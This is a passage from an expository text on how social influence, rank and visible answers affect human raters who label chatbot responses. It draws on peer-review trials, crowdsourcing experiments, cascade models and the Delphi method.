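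A status cue can also sway a rater who weighs the evidence sensibly. Suppose a rater is 80% sure that response A is better, then learns that a colleague chose B. If the rater thinks the colleague is right 70% of the time, confidence in A falls to 0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or 63%, and the rater should stay with A. If the colleague is labeled "senior rater" and the rater therefore thinks they are right 85% of the time, confidence in A falls to 0.8 × 0.15 / (0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.85), or 41%, and the rater should switch. If senior raters are in fact no better than anyone else, the label has led the rater to abandon an answer they should have kept.

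Pay can become a status cue too. In another experiment that Berger and colleagues describe, researchers tested people on one invented ability and then gave them a task that needed a different one. They paid high scorers 25 cents a trial and low scorers 10 cents, and admitted that they based pay on the score only because they had no better information. The irrelevant score then affected who deferred to whom. GlobalLogic pays its "super raters" more than its generalists, so raters who know one another's pay band may form a ranking even without a badge.

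Participants in these experiments were told that taking a partner's advice was legitimate and necessary, and the theory covers only groups that see their task this way. The effect should be weaker when raters are told to record their own opinion, as Meta's were for Community Alignment, and believe the instruction. The theory fits a discussion meant to reach consensus much better.

### What remains when nobody has a name

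Hiding names removes the status cue but leaves the other person's answer on the screen. In Deutsch and Gerard's line-matching experiment, partitions between the students lowered the average number of conforming answers only from 7.08 to 5.92. People doing the task alone make less than one error on average, so most of the influence remained. Some of it was probably informational, since three strangers who agree on what they see are usually right.

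Having students write their own answers on paper before learning what the others had said reduced the errors far more. Those who sat face to face then went along only 1.67 times on average, even though they hadn't signed the sheet and nobody collected it. Students behind partitions went along 1.37 times, but the average was 3.90 for those behind partitions who wrote on an erasable pad and wiped each answer away. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that students who wrote in ink on paper felt that someone might see their answers.

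They also had some students sign the sheets and hand them to the experimenter. These students went along 2.52 times face to face and 1.38 times behind partitions. At least behind partitions, then, being identifiable to the experimenter didn't make them conform more than students with unsigned sheets did. They also conformed far less than students who wrote nothing down. But unlike most supervisors, the experimenter had no opinion for them to agree with and no power over their income.

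Hiding names helps less once raters have committed to an answer. Partitions cut the errors by 1.16 when students wrote nothing down and by 0.30 when they wrote on an unsigned sheet. An organiser who can make only one change should probably collect a first-round label from everybody rather than hide names. UAI also collected first-round scores, but senior reviewers still gained influence when names were visible, presumably because reviewers then discussed the papers and could change their scores.

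### Arguments for showing names

People may work harder if colleagues can see who did what. The medical journal BMJ tested this idea in a series of trials, each of which made reviewers slightly more visible than the last. Nobody in rating work seems to have tested it as thoroughly.

In the first trial, van Rooyen, Godlee and Evans (1998) took 527 manuscripts, each with two reviewers, and randomised whether a reviewer's identity would be revealed to the co-reviewer. Among the 467 manuscripts that completed the trial, reviews by named reviewers scored 2.96 for quality and those by masked reviewers 2.82, with no significant difference in recommendations or time taken. A later BMJ paper describes the gain in quality as statistically significant but too small to matter to an editor, who would want a difference of at least 0.4 on the five-point scale. A review that editors judge to be thorough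 and constructive can still reach the wrong verdict.

A second BMJ trial told authors their reviewers' names. According to a summary by ASAPbio, a non-profit that works on scientific publishing, this had no important effect on quality either, but more reviewers declined to take part.

In a third study, *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers that their signed reviews might be posted on the web*, van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans (2010) told half of the reviewers that anyone might be able to read their signed reports. Those reviewers took an average of 182 minutes, compared with 157 for the others, and editors scored their reviews 3.40 compared with 3.36, a difference well within chance. Of the 1,039 people the journal approached, 55% declined, so the people who dislike signing had mostly left before the comparison began, and they might have been the ones whose work would have changed. For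 a contractor paying by the hour, the same pattern would raise the cost per label by 16% with no measurable benefit.

None of these three trials had an answer key. Godlee and colleagues (1998) came closer by inserting eight weaknesses into a paper and sending it to reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on about two of the eight on average, whether or not they had to sign their reports. This is probably the most useful accountability result for rating work, because the trial measured whether reviewers noticed mistakes.

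Other evidence favours signed reviews. *A multi-disciplinary perspective on emergent and future innovations in peer review* describes a study in which signed reviews were better and more courteous, but took longer. Reviewers who signed were also more likely to recommend publication. They may have read more carefully and found more to like, or they may have been reluctant to put their names to a rejection. Raters whose names are visible may be similarly reluctant to mark a colleague's preferred response as worse.

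Accountability probably helps most when people don't know what their audience wants to hear. A rater who must defend a choice to someone with unknown views has to think about the objections to it. If the rater knows that the reviewer dislikes long answers, the easiest way to avoid criticism is to choose the shorter one. Contractors could ask raters for written reasons and have someone whose tastes the raters don't know judge those reasons.

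Another argument for disclosure is that names convey useful expertise. A nurse ought to take a pharmacist's view of a dose seriously, but the organiser can give the pharmacist's label more weight afterwards without telling the nurse. The case for disclosure is stronger when raters discuss their answers, because knowing someone's background can help them follow that person's argument. The UAI survey offers little support for this, since reviewers reported understanding one another about equally well with names (4.06 out of 5) and without them (4.03). A pharmacist can also explain why the dose is safe, and the nurse can assess the explanation without seeing a job title.

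In the UAI trial, reviewers didn't appear to slack off when they were anonymous to one another. They posted more than named reviewers did and rated their colleagues' effort slightly higher (3.37 against 3.17), though the difference in ratings could easily be due to chance. This is little evidence about people whom nobody at all can identify, who might still slack off.

Visible names are poor protection against fake accounts, such as one person working under five identities, because a cheat can invent five names. Checking documents and payment details works better, and the contractor can do that without showing anything to other raters. Visible names also make it easier for raters to find one another outside the project and agree on answers. However, one UAI respondent argued that a reviewer with a hidden interest could more easily steer an anonymous discussion.

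### Pseudonyms and role labels

An organiser can give raters some information about one another without giving full names. The options differ in what raters learn about one another and what they can do with that information.

| What raters see | Can they tell who is senior? | Can somebody build a reputation? | Can they find the person elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full name | Usually, by asking or searching | Yes | Yes |
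| Stable pseudonym | Not at first | Yes | Not easily |
| Role label, such as "expert" | Yes | No | No |
| No identity | No | No | No |

Role labels are the least attractive of these options for most preference judgments. They protect the senior person's privacy but reveal their rank, the fact most likely to cause deference. They make sense when rank settles the question, as in the extension role. If a designer has ruled that the chatbot should sound neutral, raters need to know that the ruling came from a designer.

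Stable pseudonyms let raters refer back to what someone said last week, and they let the organiser show a rater's track record without revealing a name. In X's Community Notes programme, volunteers write and rate notes that add context to posts, and they appear under stable, generated aliases instead of their account names. A rating project could easily do the same.

Raters can still gain status under a pseudonym. Berger and colleagues note that even among equals, the outcomes of early disagreements create lasting expectations about who will be right next time. A rater known only as "Blue Heron" who wins the first few arguments may end up with as much authority as a team leader. That authority is at least based on something the others have seen, but winning an argument is weak evidence of being right, especially if the more domineering rater tends to win, as one GlobalLogic worker reported.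 An organiser can avoid this by giving raters new labels for each item. "Rater 1" and "Rater 2" can then follow each other's points about the ibuprofen answer but won't recognise each other in the next comparison.

Even when names are hidden, a rater's written explanation can reveal who wrote it, whereas a bare choice of A or B does not. Reviewers can sometimes recognise a writer from phrasing or a favourite argument. *A multi-disciplinary perspective on emergent and future innovations in peer review* cites a survey in which only 62% of reviewers could not identify a paper's authors when the journal had hidden their names. Six raters who have worked together for months will probably guess correctly often. Mixing raters from several teams would help more than a stricter rule about names. Moderators also need to keep names hidden. One UAI respondent recalled a meta-reviewer who gave away a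 reviewer's name in an anonymous discussion.

Some UAI respondents proposed revealing names after the discussion ends. This would keep some of the benefits people see in visibility, such as credit for good work and contact with experienced colleagues. It works for an annual conference, but raters who meet again a few days later to discuss another batch would already know one another's names.

### Hiding raters from the people who pay them

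Anonymity among raters doesn't remove a supervisor's influence. In the Air Force experiment, the captain couldn't give the sergeants orders, and UAI's meta-reviewers didn't set anyone's wages. For raters, a higher-ranked person often also has power over them. Knowing a supervisor's opinion could therefore affect raters more than the gaps in these experiments suggest, although nobody measured that effect in them.

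Rewards can create pressure even among strangers. When Deutsch and Gerard promised theatre tickets to the most accurate groups, conformity more than doubled. Seven of the 15 students in that condition said without prompting that they had felt an obligation to the others, while none of the students without the reward mentioned one. A contractor that pays bonuses for team accuracy, or for agreement with a reviewer, could produce the same sense of obligation among raters who have never met.

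Somebody at the contractor must know who the raters are, to pay them and catch fraud, but that person needn't judge their labels. The contractor can give each rater a code and keep the list of names with whoever runs the payroll. The reviewer who checks a label then sees neither the rater's name nor their pay band. The supervisor who assigns next week's work sees a rater's results on items with known answers, but not which colleagues the rater disagreed with or whose preferred response the rater rejected. This is harder to arrange than hiding names on a screen, but it would probably do more for a rater who is afraid of losing work.

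The rater has to know about the arrangement and believe that it is followed. A rater who suspects that the supervisor can look up the code will keep matching the supervisor's taste.

### Testing this on AI raters

Participants in these experiments reviewed papers, compared lines, judged rectangles or landed aircraft, and none chose between two chatbot responses. The UAI trial is the nearest match because its reviewers made real judgements of quality with no obvious right answer. But they had weeks to argue in writing and professional reputations to protect, whereas a rater may spend a few minutes on a comparison and never hear of it again. Shorter discussions leave less time for good arguments to overcome rank, but raters may also care less about what an unfamiliar colleague thinks.

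A contractor could settle much of this on its own projects. It would randomly assign disputed comparisons to named or coded discussions and hide names and ranks from whoever makes the final decision, which UAI didn't do. To measure accuracy as well as influence, it would also plant comparisons with a known better answer, including some on which the senior rater is wrong. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as UAI's, 50% against 40%, it would need about 385 disputed comparisons in each condition, and more if the same few raters kept meeting. HelpSteer3-Preference alone had more than 40,000 comparisons.

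## Deciding when raters may see other people's answers

A nurse checking the ibuprofen dose may not know that another rater is a pharmacist, but can still be swayed by seeing that this person chose response B. So an organiser who hides names must also decide when to show raters one another's answers. The simplest rule is never to show them. Alternatively, a project can show earlier answers while the rater is still deciding, as a shopping site does with star ratings. A compromise is to lock each rater's first label, then show the other answers and record any change of mind separately.

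Hiding other people's answers prevents raters from copying them, but seeing those answers can help raters catch their own mistakes. For example, a rater who overlooked a "not" in the prompt may notice the error after seeing that everyone else chose the other response. Whether to show answers depends largely on how often raters correct a mistake this way and how often they change a correct answer to match the others.

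### Answering in turn

In 1992 Banerjee and, separately, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch published economic models of how people who decide one after another can end up ignoring what they know. The effect is usually called an informational cascade, a name taken from the title of the second paper. A cascade starts when the visible answers outweigh anything one person could know privately. From then on everybody gives the same answer, so the later answers add no new information.

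A simple version for raters assumes that one of the two responses is better and that, before reading them, the raters consider either equally likely to be the better one. Each rater's private reading, which economists call a signal, is right 70% of the time, and the errors are independent. The raters know all this and want to be right. Each answers once, after seeing all the earlier answers but not the reasons for them. If the evidence is evenly balanced, a rater follows their own reading.

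- **Rater 1** has only a private reading and reports it.
- **Rater 2** also reports a private reading. If it contradicts rater 1's answer, the two cancel out and rater 2 follows their own.
- **Rater 3** may find that both earlier raters chose A. Even if rater 3's own reading favours B, two readings point to A and one to B. The probability that A is better is 0.7² × 0.3 / (0.7² × 0.3 + 0.3² × 0.7), or 70%, so rater 3 chooses A.
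- **Rater 4** knows that rater 3 would have chosen A in any case and learns nothing from that answer. Rater 4 therefore faces the same choice as rater 3 and also chooses A, as does everybody afterwards.

If the first two raters disagree, their answers cancel out and rater 3 is in the same position as rater 1. For the first pair, and for each new pair after a disagreement, the chance that both are right is 0.7² = 0.49, the chance that both are wrong is 0.3² = 0.09, and the chance that they disagree is 0.42. Disagreements only delay the outcome, so the chain settles on the wrong answer with probability 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%, however many raters follow.

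The table compares the accuracy of the majority when the same raters answer separately and when they answer in turn.

| Number of raters | Answering separately | Answering in turn |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 78% | 78% |
| 5 | 84% | 82% |
| 11 | 92% | 84% |
| 21 | 97% | 84% |

A thousand raters answering in turn are thus about as accurate as five who answer separately. But with a panel of three, answering in turn doesn't reduce accuracy, and with five it reduces accuracy by two percentage points. If raters behaved as they do in the model, cascades would hardly matter on the small panels that companies use.

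The result depends on how raters treat close calls. If a rater whose own reading conflicts with the only visible answer tosses a coin, the risk of settling on the wrong answer rises from 16% to 25%. If raters follow the crowd only when one answer leads by three, the risk falls to 7%. Following the crowd sooner makes a rater more accurate, but it deprives later raters of a piece of evidence, so the company is more likely to end up with the wrong answer.

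A long run of matching answers also looks like stronger evidence than it is. The hundredth rater in a cascade may see 99 identical answers, but these rest on a lead of only two private readings, so they justify about 84% confidence. A rater who mistakes them for 99 independent judgments will be almost certain of the answer, as will a company that reads the finished labels that way. A better-informed rater can break the cascade only if their own reading is right more than 84% of the time and they trust it.

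### Crowdworkers who saw earlier votes

The experiment closest to commercial rating is in *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Eickhoff, 2018). Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, earned three cents a label for judging whether a document was relevant to a topic. Experts at NIST, the US standards institute, had already judged the same documents, so Eickhoff could check the workers' answers against theirs.

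Eickhoff showed some workers, next to each option, a made-up count of how many of ten earlier workers had chosen it. The more votes workers saw for "relevant", the more likely they were to choose it, whether or not the experts agreed. Splits between 4–6 and 6–4 made little difference, but lopsided splits shifted answers strongly, somewhat more towards "relevant" than away from it.

When Eickhoff then showed workers the real earlier votes, accuracy fell from 80% to 76%. In a larger run with 4,500 topic-document pairs and three workers per pair, accuracy was 69% with visible votes and 79% without. The loss varied widely across the nine sets and was statistically significant in six. On one set of news articles accuracy fell from 82% to 60%, while on two of the three sets of medical articles it fell by only one percentage point.

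Eickhoff attributes the drop in accuracy to later workers following early mistakes. This can't fully explain the drop, because a worker who copies somebody who is right 80% of the time will also be right 80% of the time. In the cascade model, followers are even more accurate than they would be alone. Perhaps workers also read less carefully once they could see an answer, which would be tempting at three cents a label. Chance may have contributed too, because a few wrong first votes can lead to many wrong labels.

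The model's reassuring figures for panels of three and five raters depend on everyone still reading both responses, so a small panel isn't safe if seeing other people's answers makes raters read less.

Systems trained on the labels also performed worse when the workers had seen votes. Eickhoff trained a neural network to rank search results and scored its rankings from 0 to 1 against the experts' judgments. On web pages, it scored 0.30 when trained on labels from workers who hadn't seen votes and 0.20 when trained on labels from workers who had. The scores were 0.21 and 0.15 for medical articles, and 0.28 and 0.23 for news. In all three cases, the network trained on labels from workers who had seen votes did worse than a standard formula that needs no training. Another learned ranker's scores fell less, by between 0.01 and 0.04.

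This warning is useful for anyone training a reward model. But relevance judgments have something close to a correct answer, while a choice between two chatbot responses may be less clearly right or wrong. Draws, Rieger and colleagues warn in *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* that such biases go unnoticed unless someone looks for them.

### Votes that contain no information

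People may favor an item with a high vote count because the item is good or because the count influences them. To separate the two, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, followed 101,281 comments on a social news site over five months and gave some of them, at random, a single early vote up or down. These votes contained no information about the comments, so any effect on later readers came from influence alone.

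An early upvote on a comment made the next viewer 32% more likely to upvote it and raised its final rating by 25% on average. Early downvotes had no lasting effect because other users corrected them. According to MIT News, early upvotes led to more upvotes in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, general news or "fun".

*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) reports two similar experiments in which random upvotes raised the final ratings of posts by 11% but had no effect on those of comments. Random downvotes lowered the ratings of posts by 5% and comments by 37%, although Muchnik and colleagues had found that users corrected for such downvotes. Early votes evidently affect later ratings on both kinds of site, but nobody could use these results to predict which way ratings would drift in a particular project.

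Muchnik and colleagues attribute the effect partly to changed opinions and partly to higher turnout, since people on a website choose whether to vote. The turnout part wouldn't occur in paid rating, where a contractor assigns comparisons to raters, but a visible answer can still change what they choose.

Invented scores can also influence experts. For *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues recruited 277 faculty members at seven US medical schools to review 47 short research proposals. Each reviewer scored a proposal from 1 to 8. Most then saw a range of scores, such as "2–5", supposedly from other reviewers, and could change their own score. The experimenters had made up the range and always placed it entirely above or below the reviewer's score.

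Reviewers changed their scores in 47% of these reviews, usually by one point, and in all but one case they moved towards the invented scores. A control group had the same chance to revise but saw no other scores, and changed none of its 30 reviews. The chance to revise therefore did not by itself lead reviewers to change their scores.

The experimenters also varied how they described the other reviewers. Reviewers revised in 46.5% of cases when told that the scores came from life scientists in a similar area, and in 47.2% when told that they came from data scientists. This suggests that the other reviewers' field hardly matters, at least for proposals that combine the two subjects, though reviewers may not have noticed the description. The descriptions gave no rank, so the experiment doesn't show whether senior reviewers would have had more influence.

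Reviewers in the top tenth by h-index, a measure of how much other scientists cite someone's work, changed their scores about 24 percentage points less often than others. Women changed theirs about 13 points more often than men, even after the researchers allowed for career stage and confidence. Nobody knew who the other reviewers were, so hiding names doesn't fully solve the problem of rank. If senior raters keep their answers and junior raters change theirs, the final answers will drift towards the seniors' opinions.

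That drift might be useful if the people who stood firm were better judges. Teplitskiy and colleagues measured a review's quality by how close its score was to the average of the other reviewers' scores, and found almost no correlation between quality and the reviewer's h-index (0.06). Closeness to the average is a weak measure of quality, but the result doesn't support the idea that the most cited reviewers were right to stand firm.

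Reviewers who had given a very high score lowered it 64% of the time, while those who had given a very low score raised it only 24% of the time. Teplitskiy and colleagues conclude that low scores are "sticky", which would favour safe proposals over daring ones. But at the ends of the scale, the experimenters couldn't randomise whether reviewers saw higher or lower scores, because someone who has given an 8 can only see lower ones. In the middle of the scale, where they could randomise this, reviewers moved up and down about equally often (50% and 48%). People who give very low scores may simply be harder to persuade, so an organiser shouldn't assume that raters follow criticism more readily than praise.

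### When seeing other answers helps

In several experiments, people became more accurate after seeing what others thought. Judging these results requires separating individual accuracy from group accuracy.

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate quantities such as the number of murders registered in Switzerland in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles in groups of 12, gave five estimates for each of six questions, and earned money for accuracy. Between rounds they saw the group's average, everyone's individual estimates, or nothing.

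The students' estimates hardly changed when they couldn't see anyone else's. When they saw others' estimates, their own moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group's collective estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The true answer, at first in the middle of the group's range, also ended up closer to its edge, so the range would have misled anyone who relied on it. This happened more when students saw only the average than when they saw every estimate.

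Lorenz and colleagues analyse the results with an identity called the diversity prediction theorem. For any set of estimates:

collective error = average individual error − diversity

Collective error is the squared distance between the group's average estimate and the truth. Average individual error is the average squared distance between each estimate and the truth, and diversity is the average squared distance between each estimate and the group's average.

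Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 70, 90 and 170. Their average is 110, so the collective squared error is 100. The average individual squared error is 1,967, and the diversity, which is the average squared distance from the group's average, is 1,867. Now each person sees the average and moves halfway towards it, to 90, 100 and 140. The average individual squared error drops to 567 and the diversity to 467. Everyone is closer to the truth, but the group's average is still 110 and its squared error is still 100.

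This may explain much of the apparent conflict with *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (Gürçay, Mellers and Baron, 2014). In that study, students answered 16 questions alone, chatted online for 90 seconds in groups of 8–10, then answered again privately. Individual estimates improved significantly on 12 of the questions, while students who worked alone and answered twice improved on none. The researchers also reanalysed the Zurich data with their own tests and found social influence had helped there too.

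Their main tests compare individuals' errors, which can shrink without any benefit to the group. But they also found that the people with the best first estimates changed them less than the others did on 12 of the 16 questions, and the people with the worst first estimates changed theirs more on all 16. The group could benefit from this pattern, because its average shifts towards the truth when less accurate people revise their estimates more than accurate people do. Their students could also exchange reasons, whereas the Zurich students saw only numbers.

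A company gains little from showing raters other people's answers if this only improves individual answers. The company already has the other person's answer, so it could combine the two answers itself and keep both.

Who sees whose answers can also affect a group's accuracy. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, randomly assigned people to a decentralised network, a centralised network or a control group. Participants estimated quantities such as the calories in food, according to Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?* Group estimates improved in the decentralised networks and got worse in the centralised ones. Becker and colleagues argue that under general conditions "influence, not independence" produces the most accurate group judgments.

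This is probably the best argument against keeping answers private permanently. It doesn't support letting everyone see the team leader's choice, which makes the network about as centralised as it can be. An organiser who wants the benefit would show each rater a few other raters' answers, without showing any one rater's answer to everyone.

Even then, the benefit depends on the group's first answers. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) uses a mathematical model to argue that the question of whether influence helps is "ill-defined", because the outcome depends on how diverse and accurate those answers are. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and similarly concluded that the effect depends on how the first estimates are spread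 around the truth, as well as on the shape of the network.

Most preference raters in a group may often be wrong before they see each other's votes. If the guidelines have taught most of them to reward hedging, as OpenAI suspected with InstructGPT, the majority may prefer an evasive answer to a simple factual question. Showing the votes would then convert the few raters who chose the direct answer. Seeing other raters' votes cannot correct an error that most of the group shares, and it can remove the dissent that would have revealed the error.

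Another difficulty is that these experiments asked for numerical estimates. Someone who estimates 170 and learns that the average is 110 can adjust their estimate slightly. A rater choosing between A and B can only stay or switch, so a small increase in doubt either has no effect or reverses the label. An eight-point preference scale would help only if the developer kept all eight points for training.

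### Locking a first-round label

Locking gives the organiser most of the benefits of each of the other two designs. The first-round labels are as independent as if raters had never seen each other's answers, and the revised labels reflect whatever the raters learned from one another. Teplitskiy and colleagues likewise protected the applicants in their experiment by basing awards only on the reviewers' initial scores. They calculated that only two of six winners would have kept their place if the revised scores had counted.

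Recording their answers may also help people stick to them, as it did for Deutsch and Gerard's students. In *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) varied who was asked to open the discussion of a paper at a 2020 machine-learning conference, after the reviewers had filed their scores. Rastogi and colleagues report finding no sign that the others followed whoever spoke first.

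One round of revision is probably enough for most projects. In an estimation task in *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, people in groups of six answered three times. Their median error, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after the first revision and to 9.8 after the second. These are individual errors, so even the larger drop may not mean that the groups became more accurate.

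Having both answers also shows who changed their mind. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes using this to improve the group's estimate, and *Accuracy-Risk Trade-Off Due to Social Learning in Crowd-Sourced Financial Predictions* cites evidence that selecting people who resist influence has improved collective accuracy. This fits Gürçay and colleagues' finding that the best-informed students changed their answers least, but fits less well with the highly cited reviewers, who also changed less but whose scores were no closer to the consensus. Before giving extra weight to raters who resist influence, an organiser should check on items with known answers that they are more accurate and not just more senior.

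Even when first answers are locked, raters may choose safer ones if they know that others will see them. In Zurich, students' first estimates seemed less varied when they expected to share them, even though nobody had yet seen anyone else's. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that students felt uneasy about being far from the rest. Showing only totals would help, as would telling raters in advance that nobody can trace an answer to them. Raters may also hurry through the first answer if they expect to fix it later, so any accuracy bonus should depend on the first-round label.

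Raters can also become attached to an answer they gave too early. Eickhoff had some workers guess a document's relevance from its age, its length and a random number called the "k-Index", then showed them the text and asked them to update. Their final answers were right 67% of the time, compared with 81% for workers who saw everything at once. An organiser should therefore lock the label only after the rater has seen both complete responses and any reference material, not after a quick first impression.

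The company must then decide which answer to train on. The first-round label is the safer default. To test whether the revised labels are better, it can use items with known answers and compare how often the majority is right with the first-round labels and with the revised ones. Counting how many raters corrected a mistake isn't enough, because individuals can improve while the majority gets no better.

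If raters are meant to judge independently, the organiser should show them each other's arguments after the first round rather than the vote counts, because a count gives a rater no reason to change their answer except that others answered differently.

### Suggested answers from an AI model

A rating tool may display a language model's suggested answer and ask the rater to confirm or change it. The rater then sees an answer before giving one, even though no colleague's name or vote is shown. Eickhoff's workers saw human votes rather than AI suggestions, so we are inferring that AI suggestions would have the same effects. Raters who believed the model was usually right would probably be at least as tempted to read less.

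A suggestion from a model could do more harm than one from a colleague because every rater on the project sees suggestions from the same model. If the model is biased toward long answers, it will push thousands of labels in that direction, and the errors won't cancel out when the company pools the labels.

Suppose five raters are each right 70% of the time. If they judge alone, the majority is right 84% of the time. Now suppose they see a model's suggestion on each comparison, and each rater independently accepts it half the time and otherwise judges alone. If the model is also right 70% of the time, the majority is right only 75% of the time. If the model is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 83% of the time, still slightly worse than without suggestions. The suggestions start to help once the model is right about 82% of the time. At 90%, the majority is also right 90% of the time,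 no better than the model alone.

Suggestions can also make the model look better than it is. A model that is right 80% of the time and an independent rater who is right 70% of the time will agree on 62% of comparisons (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). If the rater accepts the suggestion half the time, they will agree on 81%. A company that uses these labels to test whether the model can replace human raters would see a 19-point rise in agreement caused entirely by showing people the model's answers, and on questions of taste it would have no answer key to reveal the mistake.

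Showing a confidence score beside the model's suggestion may add to the pressure to accept it. *Accuracy-Risk Trade-Off Due to Social Learning in Crowd-Sourced Financial Predictions* cites evidence that seeing other people's confidence can lead people to change their predictions for the worse. If the suggestion is left blank on some items, raters might take that as a sign that something is wrong with the item. When Eickhoff added three uninformative fields to each document, workers called 59% of documents relevant if the fields were filled in and 44% if they read "unknown".

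Locking works here as well. The rater judges the two ibuprofen answers alone, and the tool reveals the model's choice only afterwards, perhaps only when the rater and the model disagree. The rater can then check the dose again. But if the company shows the suggestion only when they disagree, it will catch mistakes that only the rater makes and miss those the model makes too. A random sample of the comparisons where they agree should therefore go to another rater who sees no suggestion.

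## Collecting judgements in anonymous rounds

In the Delphi procedure, participants lock in a first answer, see what others said and can then revise. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer introduced it in 1953 at RAND, a research institute in California. The organiser hides who gave which answer and controls everything the participants learn about one another's views.

Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, describes a basic exercise that runs as follows:

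1. Everyone answers the same questions alone, usually with a number.
2. The organiser summarises the answers without naming anybody. The usual summary is the median, which is the middle answer, and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers.
3. Everyone sees the summary and answers again, changing their answer or keeping it.
4. After a few rounds, the organiser takes the median of the last answers as the group's answer. Nobody has to agree with it.

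Each part of the method addresses a complaint about meetings. Anonymity limits the influence of dominant individuals, who sway a group by talking the most but don't necessarily know the most. Controlled feedback reduces irrelevant talk, much of which is about members' own interests. Taking a median reduces pressure to conform, because every answer counts even if members still disagree widely at the end.

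Many later users have dropped that last protection. *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration* (Logullo, van Zuuren and colleagues, 2024) defines Delphi for medical researchers by its anonymity, repeated rounds and controlled feedback, but doesn't include a statistical group answer. *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* (Schifano and Niederberger, 2025) reviewed 287 health studies that used Delphi to reach a consensus. In 81% of them, consensus meant that a certain percentage of the panel agreed, typically 70%, 75% or 80%. Continuing the rounds until enough people agree brings back the pressure that the median was meant to remove.

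### The RAND experiments

Dalkey and his colleagues tested the procedure in 1968, mostly on students from the University of California, Los Angeles. They asked questions whose answers could be found in an almanac, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. The students didn't know the answers but could make informed guesses, which the researchers could check.

Two of the experiments compared Delphi with discussion. In the first, ten graduate students working at RAND for the summer formed two groups of five. Each group answered ten questions by questionnaire over four rounds, with members in separate cubicles, and another ten face to face. In the face-to-face sessions, the groups picked a leader at random, listed what they knew, worked out several estimates and tried to agree on one. The questionnaire median was closer to the truth on 13 questions and the face-to-face answer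 on seven. This result alone is weak evidence, because tossing a coin for each question would produce a split at least that uneven about 26% of the time.

In the second experiment, 23 people estimated 20 quantities, saw the medians and quartiles, and estimated again. They then discussed the questions in groups of two or three and made a third private estimate. The table shows what happened to the median of all 23 estimates. It also shows the results of feedback in eleven groups across the whole series.

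| Change | Median more accurate | Unchanged | Less accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| After feedback, 23 people | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| After the later discussion | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| First estimate to last | 11 | 0 | 9 |
| After feedback, eleven groups | 89 | 80 | 51 |

Feedback did slightly better than discussion here, but the discussion took place after the feedback, when there may have been less left to correct. The last row is much stronger evidence. Of the medians that changed, 64% improved, and none of the eleven groups had more medians get worse than improve.

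People might also improve just by thinking again. To check this, the researchers had two groups answer twice without feedback. One group's medians improved on nine questions and got worse on nine, and the other's improved on four and got worse on seven. The medians of a comparison group that got feedback improved on eight and got worse on five. When the first two groups received feedback in a third round, one group's medians improved on six and got worse on six, and the other's improved on nine and got worse on five. Feedback probably helps more than rethinking, but these differences are small.

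Dalkey also cites a study by Campbell, who had graduate students forecast 16 economic indicators. Delphi groups were more accurate on 13 indicators, and groups that could talk freely were more accurate on two. Campbell then asked each group to discuss four or five of the indicators and agree on an answer. Discussion made the two Delphi groups' answers worse in seven cases out of nine, but improved the other groups' answers in six out of nine.

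Answering almanac questions is very different from comparing chatbot responses. Dalkey and Brown (1971), in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, found that Delphi worked at least as well on short-range predictions, which makes the evidence slightly more relevant. But the participants were still students and recent graduates who had to recall or guess facts, whereas a rater has both responses on the screen and can check them.

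### What changed besides the names

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of anonymity. In the first RAND experiment, people in the face-to-face groups knew who was speaking, heard everyone's reasons and had to agree on one answer. People in the questionnaire groups didn't know who had given which answer, they received a controlled summary, and a formula determined the group's final answer. Any of these differences could have produced the 13–7 split.

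In the second experiment, people talked face to face but then gave private estimates, and the researchers took the median. Discussion did no net harm under those conditions, with nine medians improving and eight getting worse. Having to agree may have done more damage in the first experiment than knowing who was speaking, but this is only a guess, because the groups in the second were smaller and their members had already seen feedback. The UAI 2022 trial is better evidence on the effect of names, because its organisers changed only whether reviewers could see them.

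### Why agreement rises faster than accuracy

Dalkey found that people who kept their first estimate tended to have been more accurate than people who changed it. Gürçay and colleagues found the same helpful pattern.

But people changed their answers mainly because they were far from the median. Distance from the true answer had a much weaker effect. Dalkey concluded that the answers had therefore converged more than their accuracy justified. If a group that has had feedback and a group that hasn't show the same narrow spread of answers, the group without feedback is likely to be closer to the truth.

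A median changes only when a rater's answer crosses it. Similarly, when raters choose between A and B, a rater who switches to the majority's answer can't change the majority label.

Suppose seven raters judge independently, and each is right 70% of the time. They then see the vote count, and each rater in the minority has a 50% chance of switching to the majority.

| | Before the count | After the count |
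|---|---|---|
| Each rater right | 70% | 79% |
| Average pairwise agreement | 58% | 76% |
| Majority right | 87% | 87% |

Individual raters look better and agree much more, but the company gets the same majority label on every comparison. It also loses half of the dissenting votes it could have used to identify close comparisons. Raters can correct a wrong majority only by switching against it, and a vote count gives them no reason to do that.

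### Sackman's criticism

Six years after the RAND experiments, Harold Sackman, also at RAND, recommended that companies and governments stop using conventional Delphi. In *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), he called its results "specious consensus". He argued that showing people the median in effect tells them that it is the correct answer, and that anybody who holds out faces another tedious round of the same questions.

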